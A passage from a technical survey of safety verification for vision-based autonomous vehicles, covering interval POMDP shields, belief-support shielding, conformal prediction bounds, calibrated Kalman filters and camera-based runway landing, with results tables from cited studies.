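Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead test whether an existing model still fits after the environment changes. They build an interval Markov decision process from the original data and then collect new runs. For each cell, they calculate the probability, given the new data, that the error rates lie inside the original intervals. The median of these probabilities over all cells is their measure of the model's validity.

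In a simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal whose position it could only estimate. In four familiar environments, the measure was between 0.65 and 0.78, and the vehicle always reached the goal. In ten others, where the estimates had a constant bias, the measure was zero, and the vehicle's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%.

These cases were easy to distinguish because the bias was at least 2.45 units, while the vehicle only had to come within 2 units of the goal. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not label them conclusively. The median can also look good when the model is wrong in almost half of the cells, including those where an accident is most likely. Their theorem requires the model to fit in all cells, but they used the median because they found the lowest value too sensitive to cells with little data.

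Wider intervals make the model more likely to fit a new environment, but they also weaken its safety guarantee. In the familiar environments, the model guaranteed only a 58% chance of success, although every test run succeeded. Like the earlier models, it also draws the environment's random influence independently at each step, so new data could match all its error rates and still contain much longer runs of errors than it predicts.

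## Blocking unsafe actions when the detector's error rates are known only within limits

Engineers can also use a table of error rates while the vehicle is moving. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield, a safety filter for discrete actions such as "steer left" or "go straight", that combines all the detector's reports so far with the confidence intervals for its error rates.

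### From one belief to a set of beliefs

When a system has a finite number of states, a filter can represent its estimate as a belief, which gives the probability of each possible state. The filter updates the belief in two steps, much as a Kalman filter does. Let $b(s)$ be the current probability of state $s$, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ moves the system from $s$ to $s'$. The predicted probability of $s'$ is

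$$q(s')=\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The detector then makes a report $y$. Bayes' rule multiplies each predicted probability by the rate $p(y\mid s')$ at which the detector gives that report in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{p(y\mid s')\,q(s')}{\sum_r p(y\mid r)\,q(r)}.$$

For example, suppose the predicted probability that an aircraft is near the edge of a taxiway is 0.1, and otherwise it is at the centre. The engineers know from test images that the detector reports "centre" with a probability of 0.05 to 0.20 at the edge and 0.85 to 0.95 at the centre. The detector now reports "centre". With the midpoints of the two intervals, the probability of being near the edge is

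$$\frac{0.1\times0.125}{0.1\times0.125+0.9\times0.9}\approx1.5\%.$$

With the most favourable rates (0.05 and 0.95) it is about 0.6%, and with the least favourable (0.20 and 0.85) about 2.5%. The filter must therefore keep a set of beliefs instead of one. Scarbro and Mangal call the whole model an interval partially observable Markov decision process, or interval POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the controller receives reports about the state but not the state itself.

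The shield starts from a list $A(s)$ of the actions allowed in each true state, which engineers compute in advance as if the detector were perfect. It permits an action $a$ only if every belief in the set $B$ gives a probability of at least $\beta$ that the action is allowed:

$$\min_{b\in B}\ \sum_{s:\,a\in A(s)}b(s)\ \ge\ \beta.$$

In the example, suppose an action is safe only at the centre and the threshold is 98%. With the midpoint rates, the action has a 98.5% probability of being safe, so a shield that used a single belief would permit it. The lowest probability under the intervals is 97.5%, so the shield that uses them blocks the action. If the aircraft stays in place and the detector reports "centre" again, the highest probability that the aircraft is at the edge falls to about 0.6%, and the shield permits the action.

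### Enclosing the set with linear programming

The exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated to compute. Bayes' rule multiplies two uncertain quantities and divides by an uncertain total, so the set can stop being convex. Its extreme points come from combinations of interval endpoints, and each can lead to many more after the next report, so their number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

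Scarbro and Mangal enclose the set in a simpler one defined only by the lowest and highest probability of each state. They find each bound with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which all expressions are linear, so they have to rewrite the two nonlinear parts of Bayes' rule.

The first is the product $u=qw$ of a predicted probability $q$, which lies between $q^-$ and $q^+$, and an error rate $w$, which lies between $w^-$ and $w^+$. They replace it with four inequalities:

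$$u\ge q^-w+w^-q-q^-w^-,\qquad u\ge q^+w+w^+q-q^+w^+,$$
$$u\le q^+w+w^-q-q^+w^-,\qquad u\le q^-w+w^+q-q^-w^+.$$

The first inequality follows from multiplying out $(q-q^-)(w-w^-)\ge0$, and the others are similar. The true product always satisfies them, but other values can too. If $q$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15 and $w$ between 0.05 and 0.20, the product at the midpoints is 0.0125, while the inequalities allow anything from about 0.009 to 0.016. The second nonlinear part is the division, and a change of variables removes it without loss of accuracy.

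The enclosure contains every belief in the exact set, so using it can make the shield block a safe action but never allow one that the exact calculation would block. To measure this extra caution, Scarbro and Mangal compared the enclosure with a large sample of possible beliefs in 200 simulated TaxiNet runs. On average, an action's lowest probability of being allowed was 4.8 percentage points lower in the enclosure than in the sample. The true gap may be smaller because the sample can miss the worst beliefs. But a 95% threshold allows only five percentage points of risk, so a gap of this size can easily change whether the shield blocks an action.

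The method also lets the error rates change within their intervals at every step. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, illustrate the difference between fixed and changing probabilities with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probability over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that, in many models, both assumptions lead to the same worst-case performance when the controller can observe the state. Bovy and colleagues prove that the results can differ when the controller has only partial information. On TaxiNet, allowing the rates to change added about 1.5 points to the average gap.

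### Two layers of probability

The guarantee concerns a set $C$ of safe states in which engineers can keep the system with high probability if they know its true state. An action is on the list $A(s)$ if it keeps the system in $C$ at the next step with a probability of at least $\gamma$. Suppose the system starts in $C$, its motion model is exactly right, and it takes only actions that the shield permits. Then

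$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}\big(\text{the system stays in }C\text{ for }H\text{ steps}\big)\ge(\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\ge\lambda.$$

The outer probability is over the test images. With probability at least $\lambda$, the confidence intervals computed from those images all contain the true error rates. The inner probability is over what happens during a run of $H$ steps if they do. A higher $\lambda$ makes the inner bound more likely to be valid but also widens the intervals.

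The inner bound falls quickly with the length of the run. In the TaxiNet model $\gamma$ is 1, so a threshold of 95% guarantees only a $0.95^{20}\approx36\%$ chance of staying safe for 20 steps, which last two seconds at ten decisions a second. Raising that guarantee to 99% would take a threshold of 99.95%. The measured results at the 95% threshold were better than the bound. The aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs, although that 66% includes runs that ended early because the shield blocked every action.

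Like the TaxiNet chain and the braking model, the shield assumes that errors do not persist from one report to the next. In the example, two "centre" reports reduced the edge probability to at most 0.6%. But suppose glare causes the false report, and after one wrong "centre" another follows 90% of the time. The second report then adds almost no information, the edge probability can remain above 2%, and the shield would permit an action that it should block. Letting the error rates change at every step protects against this only if they stay within their intervals, and 90% is far outside the interval of 5 to 20%.

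The motion model must also be exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which engineers learn the motion probabilities from data with a stated confidence but the system observes its state directly.

### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks. TaxiNet, the taxiing aircraft from the previous section, has 16 states and 16 possible reports, but the reports are often wrong. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with traps, and there are only three possible reports for 50 states. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the 82 reports nearly identify the 82 states. In Refuel, a rover has to avoid an obstacle and keep enough energy, but the reports don't show the quantities that determine whether it is in danger.

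A neural network trained by trial and error proposed the actions. If the shield blocked one, the system took a random permitted action instead. A run failed if the system reached an unsafe state, and it got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The researchers compared five shields, with 200 runs per setting. One used the enclosure, one tracked a sample of 500 beliefs, one tracked a single belief based on the estimated error rates, one used only the latest report, and one recorded only which states were possible. For each shield with a threshold, they tried nine values and selected the one with the fewest failures.

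| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck (%) | Obstacle: failed / stuck (%) | CartPole: failed / stuck (%) | Refuel: failed / stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosed set of beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Not practical | Not practical |
| Sampled set of beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest report only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
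| Possible states only | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Not practical |

In these runs, the simulator drew new error rates from the intervals at every step. Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the most harmful fixed rates. With these rates, the enclosed set still had fewer failures than the single belief, at 27% against 37.5% on TaxiNet and 7.5% against 12% on Obstacle.

The two shields in the table that completed no TaxiNet runs had low failure rates, so the failure rate alone is a poor measure. It is fairer to compare the enclosure with the single belief at the threshold where the single belief completed the most runs. On TaxiNet, the single belief at that threshold failed in 36% of runs, got stuck in 1% and completed 63%, while the enclosure completed 53%. The enclosure's extra caution removed about ten percentage points of failures and ten of successes, which is better than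 stopping runs at random but still a large loss of completed runs. Getting stuck may be acceptable for an aircraft that can stop on the taxiway and call for help, but not for one that is about to land.

The advantage on TaxiNet is also uncertain. Choosing the best of nine thresholds on the same runs makes every shield look slightly better than it is. In a separate set of TaxiNet runs that varied the confidence level of the intervals, the lowest failure rates under harmful error rates were 27% for the enclosure and 29.5% for the single belief, which got stuck in only 0.5% of runs. The difference is clearer on Obstacle, where a single report leaves many states possible and the history of reports matters more.

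Computing time limits the method to small models. On a 48-core server processor, the enclosure took 83 milliseconds per step for TaxiNet, which has 16 states, and 643 milliseconds for Obstacle, which has 50. A vehicle that takes ten images a second has 100 milliseconds to process each one. The single belief took less than 0.04 milliseconds per step on both tasks. The sampled set was faster than the enclosure and nearly as safe, but it has no safety guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

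### Keeping only the possible states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) introduced the shield that records only which states are possible. This set of states, those with a probability above zero, is called the belief support. After each action and detector report, the shield updates the set to contain every state that the system could have reached from the old set and in which the detector could have made that report. It permits an action only if the system will still be able to avoid all unsafe states, whatever the detector reports next.

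Engineers need to know which movements and reports are possible, but not how likely they are. The guarantee is much stronger, because the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a suitable starting point is zero. Carr and colleagues tested this with learning agents on six tasks. An agent without a shield reached an unsafe state in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while the shielded agent never did.

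This works well when a report rules out most states. But a neural network can occasionally make almost any report in almost any state, so the support hardly shrinks. In the taxiway example, the edge remains possible however many times the detector reports "centre", so the shield would block the action forever. The same problem occurred on TaxiNet, where Scarbro and Mangal found no starting point from which the shield could ensure safety. The zero-failure guarantee therefore did not apply to the 9% of runs that failed.

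The number of possible supports also grows exponentially with the number of states. Fifty states have about $10^{15}$ non-empty subsets, though a system may reach only a few of them. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a task into smaller ones, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. The method handled models about a hundred times larger, but it does not make an uninformative report more useful.

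### Using a calibrated set of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no belief. The method uses conformal prediction, which the next section explains, to make the detector output a set of states instead of one. For a new image from the same source as the calibration images, this set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits only actions that are allowed in every state in the set.

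The test used a wheeled robot in a simulated version of the taxiing task. At the 95% level, the robot completed more runs than it did with a shield that treated the detector's single best guess as correct. At 99% and above, the sets grew so large that the robot was very likely to get stuck.

Scarbro and Mangal later compared this shield with their own, using the detector from the 2025 study. At the 99.5% level, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The single belief completed 38% of runs, more than the conformal shield at any level tested, partly because the conformal shield starts afresh with each image.

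### When the controller changes the states visited

The conformal guarantee is an average over the states in the calibration data. Suppose the detector's set contains the true state 99% of the time at the centre of the taxiway and 80% of the time near the edge. If 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge, the overall rate is 98%. If a new controller keeps the aircraft near the edge half the time, the rate falls to 89.5%, even though the detector is no worse in either place.

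Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their theory assumes that the first calibration data come from an unshielded system taking random actions, but the guarantee has to hold for the states that the shielded system visits. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave proving that this works for later research. The later comparison does not test the effect of a changed controller either.

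*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls a distribution shift "endogenous" when a system causes it by changing its own controller. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) correct for such a shift when pedestrians react to a car. They start with a very cautious plan and record how the pedestrians move. Before each change of plan, they calculate how far the change could alter the pedestrians' paths and add that distance to the error bound. This requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an offset for each new controller. Another option is to give more weight to recordings that resemble what the new controller will encounter, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the probability ratios this requires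 are hard to calculate in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data.

Scarbro and Mangal use a separate error rate for each state because this largely avoids the problem. A controller that visits the edge more often does not change how often the detector is wrong there. Some of the problem remains if each state is a broad cell, because a new controller may spend more time in the part of the cell where the detector is wrong most often. Cleaveland and colleagues' wider intervals would allow for this.

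### When the error rates themselves change

Fog or a dirty lens changes the error rates within each state, which can invalidate both the conformal guarantee and the interval tables. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals give some protection, because the shield remains valid for any rates inside them. But their width depends on how many test images the engineers collected, not on how much the conditions might change. With a hundred times as many images, the intervals would be about a tenth as wide, so a smaller change in the weather would move the true rates outside them.

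Engineers can instead calculate how much change a given controller could tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the largest deviation in the detector's report probabilities at which the controller still meets a performance threshold. Permitting a larger deviation can never improve the worst case, so the method can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Computing time grows at most polynomially with problem size if the rates may change during a run, but it can grow exponentially if they are unknown but fixed. The paper applies the method to models with tens of thousands of states, far more than the belief enclosure can handle. However, the method analyses a fixed controller before use and does not correct its actions during a run.

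## A Kalman filter whose confidence regions are calibrated on recorded runs

A table of error rates describes single frames, so any guarantee built on it also needs an assumption about how errors in successive frames are related. Engineers can avoid this assumption by treating each recorded run as one sample. They run the filter on many recordings with known true states, measure its error in each, and use the results to correct the uncertainty it reports. The statistical method is conformal prediction, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* for systems with neural networks because it requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

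### Ranking the recorded errors

Each run first gets a score, a number that is high if the filter did badly, such as its largest error in metres. In an example from the first section, the highest score from 99 recorded runs served as a bound that a new run would exceed with a probability of at most 1 in 100. If engineers accept a probability of 5 in 100, they can use the 95th smallest score instead. In general, with $n$ runs and an accepted failure probability $\alpha$, they use the score with rank

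$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $100\times0.95=95$.

This works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 once it is added to the list. It exceeds the bound only if it is one of the five highest, which has a probability of at most 5%.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs would not change the probability of any set of results. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement, but summer recordings followed by a new run in winter do not. The argument still holds if errors within a run are biased or correlated, because each run contributes one score.

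As in the earlier example, the stated probability is an average over possible sets of recordings. For sets of 99 runs without tied scores, the probability that the bound holds in a new run has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across sets, and it is below 90% in about one set out of 40.

Scarbro and colleagues use the same ranking to compute the sets of states in their conformal shield, and researchers also apply it to the boxes that runway detectors draw.

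### The number of runs needed for rare failures

If the accepted failure probability is very small, the formula can ask for a rank higher than $n$. No recorded score then qualifies, and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires

$$n\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Calibration requires at least 19 runs for a failure probability of 5%, 999 for one in a thousand, and about ten million for one in ten million. If each run lasts 100 seconds, ten million runs take about 32 years of continuous recording. With the minimum number of runs, the bound is the largest error in the collection, so a single bad recording determines the margin for every vehicle.

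Simulated runs are easier to produce, but a guarantee calibrated on them covers only the simulator. Kazemi Esfeh, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* that most existing conformal methods control only the mean error and are hard to tune towards rare but serious mistakes.

### What the 95% refers to

Engineers can also calibrate each time step separately, by sorting the errors from all runs at that step. The resulting bound holds with 95% probability at any given step, but the probability that it holds at every step of a 100-step run can be lower. Dividing the accepted failure probability $\alpha$ by the number of steps $T$ gives a guarantee for the whole run, but requires at least $T/\alpha-1$ recordings. For 100 steps and 95% probability, that is 1,999 recordings, compared with 19 when each run's score is its largest error.

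Neither version guarantees 95% coverage in every state, as the taxiway example in the previous section showed, or in every kind of weather. Suppose a detector is useless in rain and 4% of the recorded runs were in rain. A 95% bound can leave out all of those runs, so a car that sets off in rain has almost no protection. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain, but they need enough recordings in rain, and the car must be able to detect rain.

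### Calibrating the filter's own covariance

A fixed bound in metres ignores the Kalman filter's covariance matrix $P$, which may show, for example, that an estimate is less certain at the start of a run than later, or in one direction than in another. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein, 2026) therefore measures each error relative to $P$.

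They run the filter on every recording and calculate, at each step $t$,

$$r_t=(x_t-\hat x_t)^\top P_t^{-1}(x_t-\hat x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the true state and $\hat x_t$ the estimate. For a single quantity, this is the squared error divided by the reported variance, so $r_t=4$ means an error of two reported standard deviations. For a whole-run guarantee, the score of a run is its largest $r_t$. The ranking rule then gives a limit $c$.

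In operation, the filter works exactly as before. At each step, the confidence region contains every state $x$ that satisfies

$$(x-\hat x_t)^\top P_t^{-1}(x-\hat x_t)\le c.$$

In two dimensions, the confidence region is an ellipse. The covariance determines its proportions and direction, and the recordings determine its size. An engineer who trusts the Gaussian assumptions would keep the same proportions and direction but set the size using a limit from a standard formula. For a single quantity at a single step, that limit is 3.84.

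In the earlier car-following example, the filter reported a standard deviation of 0.71 m while the detector overestimated the distance by 3 m. The Gaussian formula gives an interval of ±1.4 m, which almost never contains the true distance. If all the recordings have the same bias, 95% of the errors at any one step are below about 4.2 m, so calibration raises the limit from 3.84 to about 35 and widens the interval to ±4.2 m. The interval is still centred on the wrong value because the filter cannot detect the bias.

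The covariance of a linear Kalman filter does not depend on the measured values, so the confidence region is no larger when the detector fails than when it works well. Calibration makes the region large enough for 95% of runs, but does not indicate when a run is one of the other 5%.

Weisman and colleagues also present two versions in which a neural network learns the shape of the region from the estimate and its covariance. One learns limits in many directions, which together enclose a convex region. The other learns a mixture of Gaussian distributions, whose region can have separate pieces if the measurements fit two different positions. Both then apply the same ranking to runs kept out of training.

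For all three versions, Weisman and colleagues prove that the region contains the true state with at least the chosen probability, either at each step or throughout the run. The system may be nonlinear, the noise need not be Gaussian, and the filter's motion model may be wrong. The guarantee does require the new run to be exchangeable with the recordings and no longer than they are. Weisman and colleagues leave distribution shifts and longer runs to future work.

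### Coverage and size of the regions

Weisman and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems. The table shows results when the target is for 5% of true states to fall outside the region. Sizes are relative to the uncalibrated region and are measured as widths for the first four systems and as areas or volumes for the last two.

| System | Uncalibrated: states outside (%) | Calibrated ellipse: states outside (%) | Size of calibrated ellipse | Size of learned convex region |
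|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Linear, heavier-tailed noise | 4.7 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Nonlinear | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Nonlinear, wrong motion model | 90.8 | 4.9 | 3.13 | 1.30 |
| Pendulum | 14.1 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 41.5 | 4.2 | 7.27 | 2.07 |

When the filter's assumptions held, calibration changed almost nothing. With the wrong motion model, the uncalibrated interval missed the true state about nine times out of ten, and the calibrated interval had to be three times as wide to correct this. The learned interval was much narrower, probably because it need not be centred on the estimate, so it can shift to correct a systematic error instead of only widening to allow for it.

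The second system has a problem over whole runs of 100 steps that doesn't show in the table. Weisman and colleagues gave the uncalibrated filter a stricter limit at each step, chosen so that at most 5% of runs should contain a miss, but with heavier-tailed noise, 13.8% did. Calibrating on whole runs reduced this to 4.7% and made the intervals 16% wider. Gaussian formulas can be accurate for ordinary errors but badly underestimate rare ones.

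The calibrated ellipse added only 0.006 milliseconds per step to the filter's computing time on the Lorenz system. These tests used simulated noise instead of a learned detector, and no controller acted on the estimates. The calibration and test runs were exchangeable by design, so the results confirm the theorem but do not show how often its conditions hold on a road.

### Conformal bounds in a safety filter

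In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues had already connected conformal prediction to a controller, to their knowledge for the first time. They used it to supply the error bound for the measurement-robust safety filter of Dean, Taylor and colleagues.

Their detector estimates the vehicle's whole state from one lidar scan, without a Kalman filter. To calibrate it, they cover the possible states with a grid, collect repeated noisy scans at each grid point $j$, and calculate a conformal bound $E_j$ there. The error bound for all states is

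$$\epsilon=\max_j E_j+(L_pL_q+1)\,g.$$

Here $g$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, $L_p$ limits how fast the scan changes with the state, and $L_q$ limits how fast the detector's output changes with the scan. This bound holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at each state, so it doesn't matter which states the controller visits. But the engineers need a simulator or test site where they can put the vehicle in every grid state, and they must know both constants. The proof also assumes the noise is the same at a state and at its nearest grid point.

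The vehicle keeps moving after each scan, so the safety filter uses a margin slightly larger than $\epsilon$ and calculates a new action before the vehicle can move farther than the extra margin. The guarantee covers one such interval. Over $m$ intervals, the guaranteed probability falls to $(1-\alpha)^m$, and this requires the noise in each new scan to be independent of the earlier noise.

In the test, a small simulated racing car drove along a hallway 1.5 m wide. It stayed safe in 93% of 100 runs, compared with 16% for an ordinary control barrier function. The guarantee is much weaker. Yang and colleagues accepted a failure probability of 25% per interval, so the guaranteed probability of safety is below 6% after ten intervals. The error bound was 0.34 and the margin 0.35, which left only 0.01 for movement during each interval. At the car's top speed of about 1.4 m/s, an interval can last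 at most 7 milliseconds, so a 30-second run has more than 4,000 intervals and its guaranteed probability of safety is practically zero.

A 95% guarantee for the same run would require a failure probability of at most about 1 in 83,000 per interval. By the sample-size rule above, every grid point would then need about 83,000 scans, but the whole calibration set contained 12,500.

### Bounds for different parts of a track

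Conformal bounds can also support a safety proof before a vehicle goes into service. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) begin with runs recorded under the controller they want to verify. They divide the states into regions and give each region $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the accepted failure probability. A run's score for a region is the largest detector error while the vehicle was there, and ranking these scores gives the region's error bound.

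The probability that any of the bounds fails during a run is at most the sum of the shares. A program then computes, step by step, every state the vehicle could reach if all errors stay within their bounds. If none of those states is unsafe and the shares add up to 5%, the vehicle is safe for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

A search algorithm chooses the regions, using recordings separate from those that determine the bounds. It prioritises tight bounds in places the vehicle visits often and early in the run, because early uncertainty affects every later step.

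Geng and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one whose bounds depend on time instead of place. In the first test, a simulated car had to climb a hill using a neural network that estimated its position from images. With seven regions, the total size of the reachable sets was 4.36, which is 21% smaller than the 5.51 from the best version of the earlier method. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the method has to follow a set of states separately in each region it overlaps. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the time-based bounds.

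The second test used a simulated racing car with a lidar, whose detector made most of its errors near a corner. The reachable sets were less than 1% smaller than with the earlier method, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from about 20 to 21 cm. Dividing the track into regions therefore helps some systems much more than others.

Geng and colleagues trained the first car's network on sharp images but blurred the images in the calibration and test runs. In the seven-region test, the detector error stayed within its bounds in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. So calibration can make up for conditions missing from the training data, as long as the calibration data contain them. The test does not cover blur that appears only after calibration.

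### When the margin changes the errors

A new controller can invalidate a conformal guarantee, as the previous section showed, and so can a safety margin based on the conformal bound. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m, and its detector's boxes are up to five pixels too short. With the camera geometry from earlier, this causes a distance error of up to 3 m. Engineers calibrate a bound of 3 m and make the car keep 3 m further back. At 33 m, the same five pixels cause an error of up to 3.6 m, so the added margin has made the 3 m bound too small.

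If the engineers recalibrate at the new distance and repeat the process, the bound settles at about 3.8 m, because each extra metre of distance adds only about a quarter of a metre of error. If each extra metre added more than a metre of error, the bound would keep growing. This requirement resembles the condition $S\varphi<1$ for the camera-guided car.

Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating in closed loop with a fixed controller. They use their bounds only to verify that controller, so the bounds never change its actions. A safety filter that uses the bound to choose actions can't do this, because its calibration runs must happen before the bound exists.

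Robust versions of conformal prediction add an allowance in advance for the change. If the engineers in the example know that the error grows by at most 0.25 m for each extra metre of distance, they can set the bound to $3/(1-0.25)=4$ m. The car then stays 34 m back, where the error is at most 3.9 m. Like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' correction for pedestrians who react to the car, this method needs a trustworthy limit on the effect of the new behaviour.

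Yang and colleagues' grid bounds the error at every state, so it needs no such limit. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also presents a calibration method for object detection whose guarantee still holds when the states a robot visits change. One way to do this is to score each recorded room by the largest error from any position in it. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the robot's route, but new rooms must still be exchangeable with the recorded ones.

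### A follower robot with three margins

A compromise is to calibrate a separate bound for each of a few zones. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, Suganda and Hu (2026) simulated a robot that follows another and must keep it in camera view. The detector makes larger errors when the leader is near the edge of the image, where an error is also most likely to make the follower lose sight of the leader.

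They define three zones by how close the follower is to losing the leader or to the limits on the distance between them. They accept a failure probability of 1% in the most dangerous zone, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the safest. As in Geng and colleagues' method, the score is the largest error in a zone during a run. The safety filter uses the bound for the current zone and changes the margin gradually at the boundaries between zones.

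| Margin | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One bound everywhere, from the safest zone | 23 |
| One bound everywhere, from the most dangerous zone | 73 |
| A bound for each zone | 95 |

The larger single bound did worse than the zone bounds because it often left the safety filter with no permitted action. A margin that is too large can therefore cause failures as well as slow a robot down.

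The accepted failure probabilities add up to 56%, so the guarantee for a run that visits all three zones is only 44%. Suganda and Hu say the measured figure is higher, at 95%, because most errors beyond the bound in the safest zone do no harm. The proof counts every such error as a failure.

The proof also assumes that the calibration runs used the same controller as the new runs. But the finished controller uses margins computed from the 450 calibration runs, so it can't have driven those runs. Separate zones reduce the effect of this mismatch but don't remove it, for the same reasons that separate error rates only reduce it in Scarbro and Mangal's shield.

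Suganda and Hu also describe *Conformal Prediction in the Loop* (Zhang, Hoxha and colleagues, 2025), which builds conformal bounds for a learned state estimator into control barrier functions for systems with random disturbances.

### Updating the bound during a run

Although Suganda and Hu call their method adaptive, its three bounds stay fixed once the robot is in use. Adaptive conformal prediction usually means changing the bound as new errors become known. A simple version starts with a bound $q_1$ and updates it after every step:

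$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\gamma\,(m_t-\alpha).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\gamma=0.1$ m and $\alpha=5\%$, the bound rises by 9.5 cm after each miss and falls by 0.5 cm after each success.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives the share of misses:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t=\alpha+\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\gamma T}.$$

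As long as the bound stays within a finite range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share of misses approaches 5%. This result does not require exchangeability, so it holds even if fog sets in halfway through the run or the controller changes.

However, the result covers only the long-run average. If the bound is 1 m and the detector error suddenly rises to 3 m, the bound is too small for the next 22 steps, or about two seconds at ten images a second. Failures could last much longer and still satisfy the average. In an hour of driving, 5% of the frames amount to three minutes, and those frames could all be consecutive.

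The update also requires feedback after each step on whether the error exceeded the bound. A car that predicts a pedestrian's path can get this feedback by later observing where the pedestrian went. Weisman and colleagues point out that a filter usually can't, because the true state remains unknown after the estimate.

Existing work on safe control mostly applies adaptive updates to quantities other than detector error. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies them to unknown disturbances to a system's motion, and Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply them to errors in a learned safety filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. To apply them to detector error, the vehicle would need a second, more accurate sensor to measure the true state. If that sensor were satellite positioning,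 the bound could adapt on an open road but not in a tunnel, where the lighting changes and the detector may start to make different errors.

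## Landing by camera: bounding the error of faults that go undetected

An adaptive bound needs a second sensor to measure the true state. When an aircraft approaches a runway, its camera can supply part of that information by itself, because aeronautical databases list the runway's exact size and location. A learned detector marks several points on the runway, and if there is no position from which they would all appear where it marked them, at least one point is wrong. Satellite navigation has long used the same idea to detect faulty signals, along with a calculation of how large an error the check could miss.

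### From runway corners to a position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-stage design. One network finds the runway and crops the image around it. A second marks known points, usually the runway's four corners. The third stage uses ordinary geometry to compute the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from those points.

The pose consists of six numbers: three for position and three for the angles of roll, pitch and yaw. For any candidate pose $\beta$, the camera's geometry gives the pixel $(\hat u_k(\beta),\hat v_k(\beta))$ at which corner $k$ should appear. The program picks the pose that minimises

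$$\sum_k\left[\frac{(u_k-\hat u_k(\beta))^2}{\sigma_{u,k}^2}+\frac{(v_k-\hat v_k(\beta))^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2}\right],$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the coordinates the network reports and the $\sigma$s are the standard deviations it predicts for them. An uncertain corner therefore has less influence on the result.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, built a network for the second stage. For each corner it computes a coarse grid of scores $h_{ij}$, turns them into weights that add up to one, and averages the grid positions $x_j$ with those weights:

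$$\hat x=\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{h_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{h_{i'j'}}}.$$

Because the result is an average, it can fall between grid cells and be accurate to less than a pixel. Another layer predicts the standard deviations. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate with error $e$ is, up to a constant,

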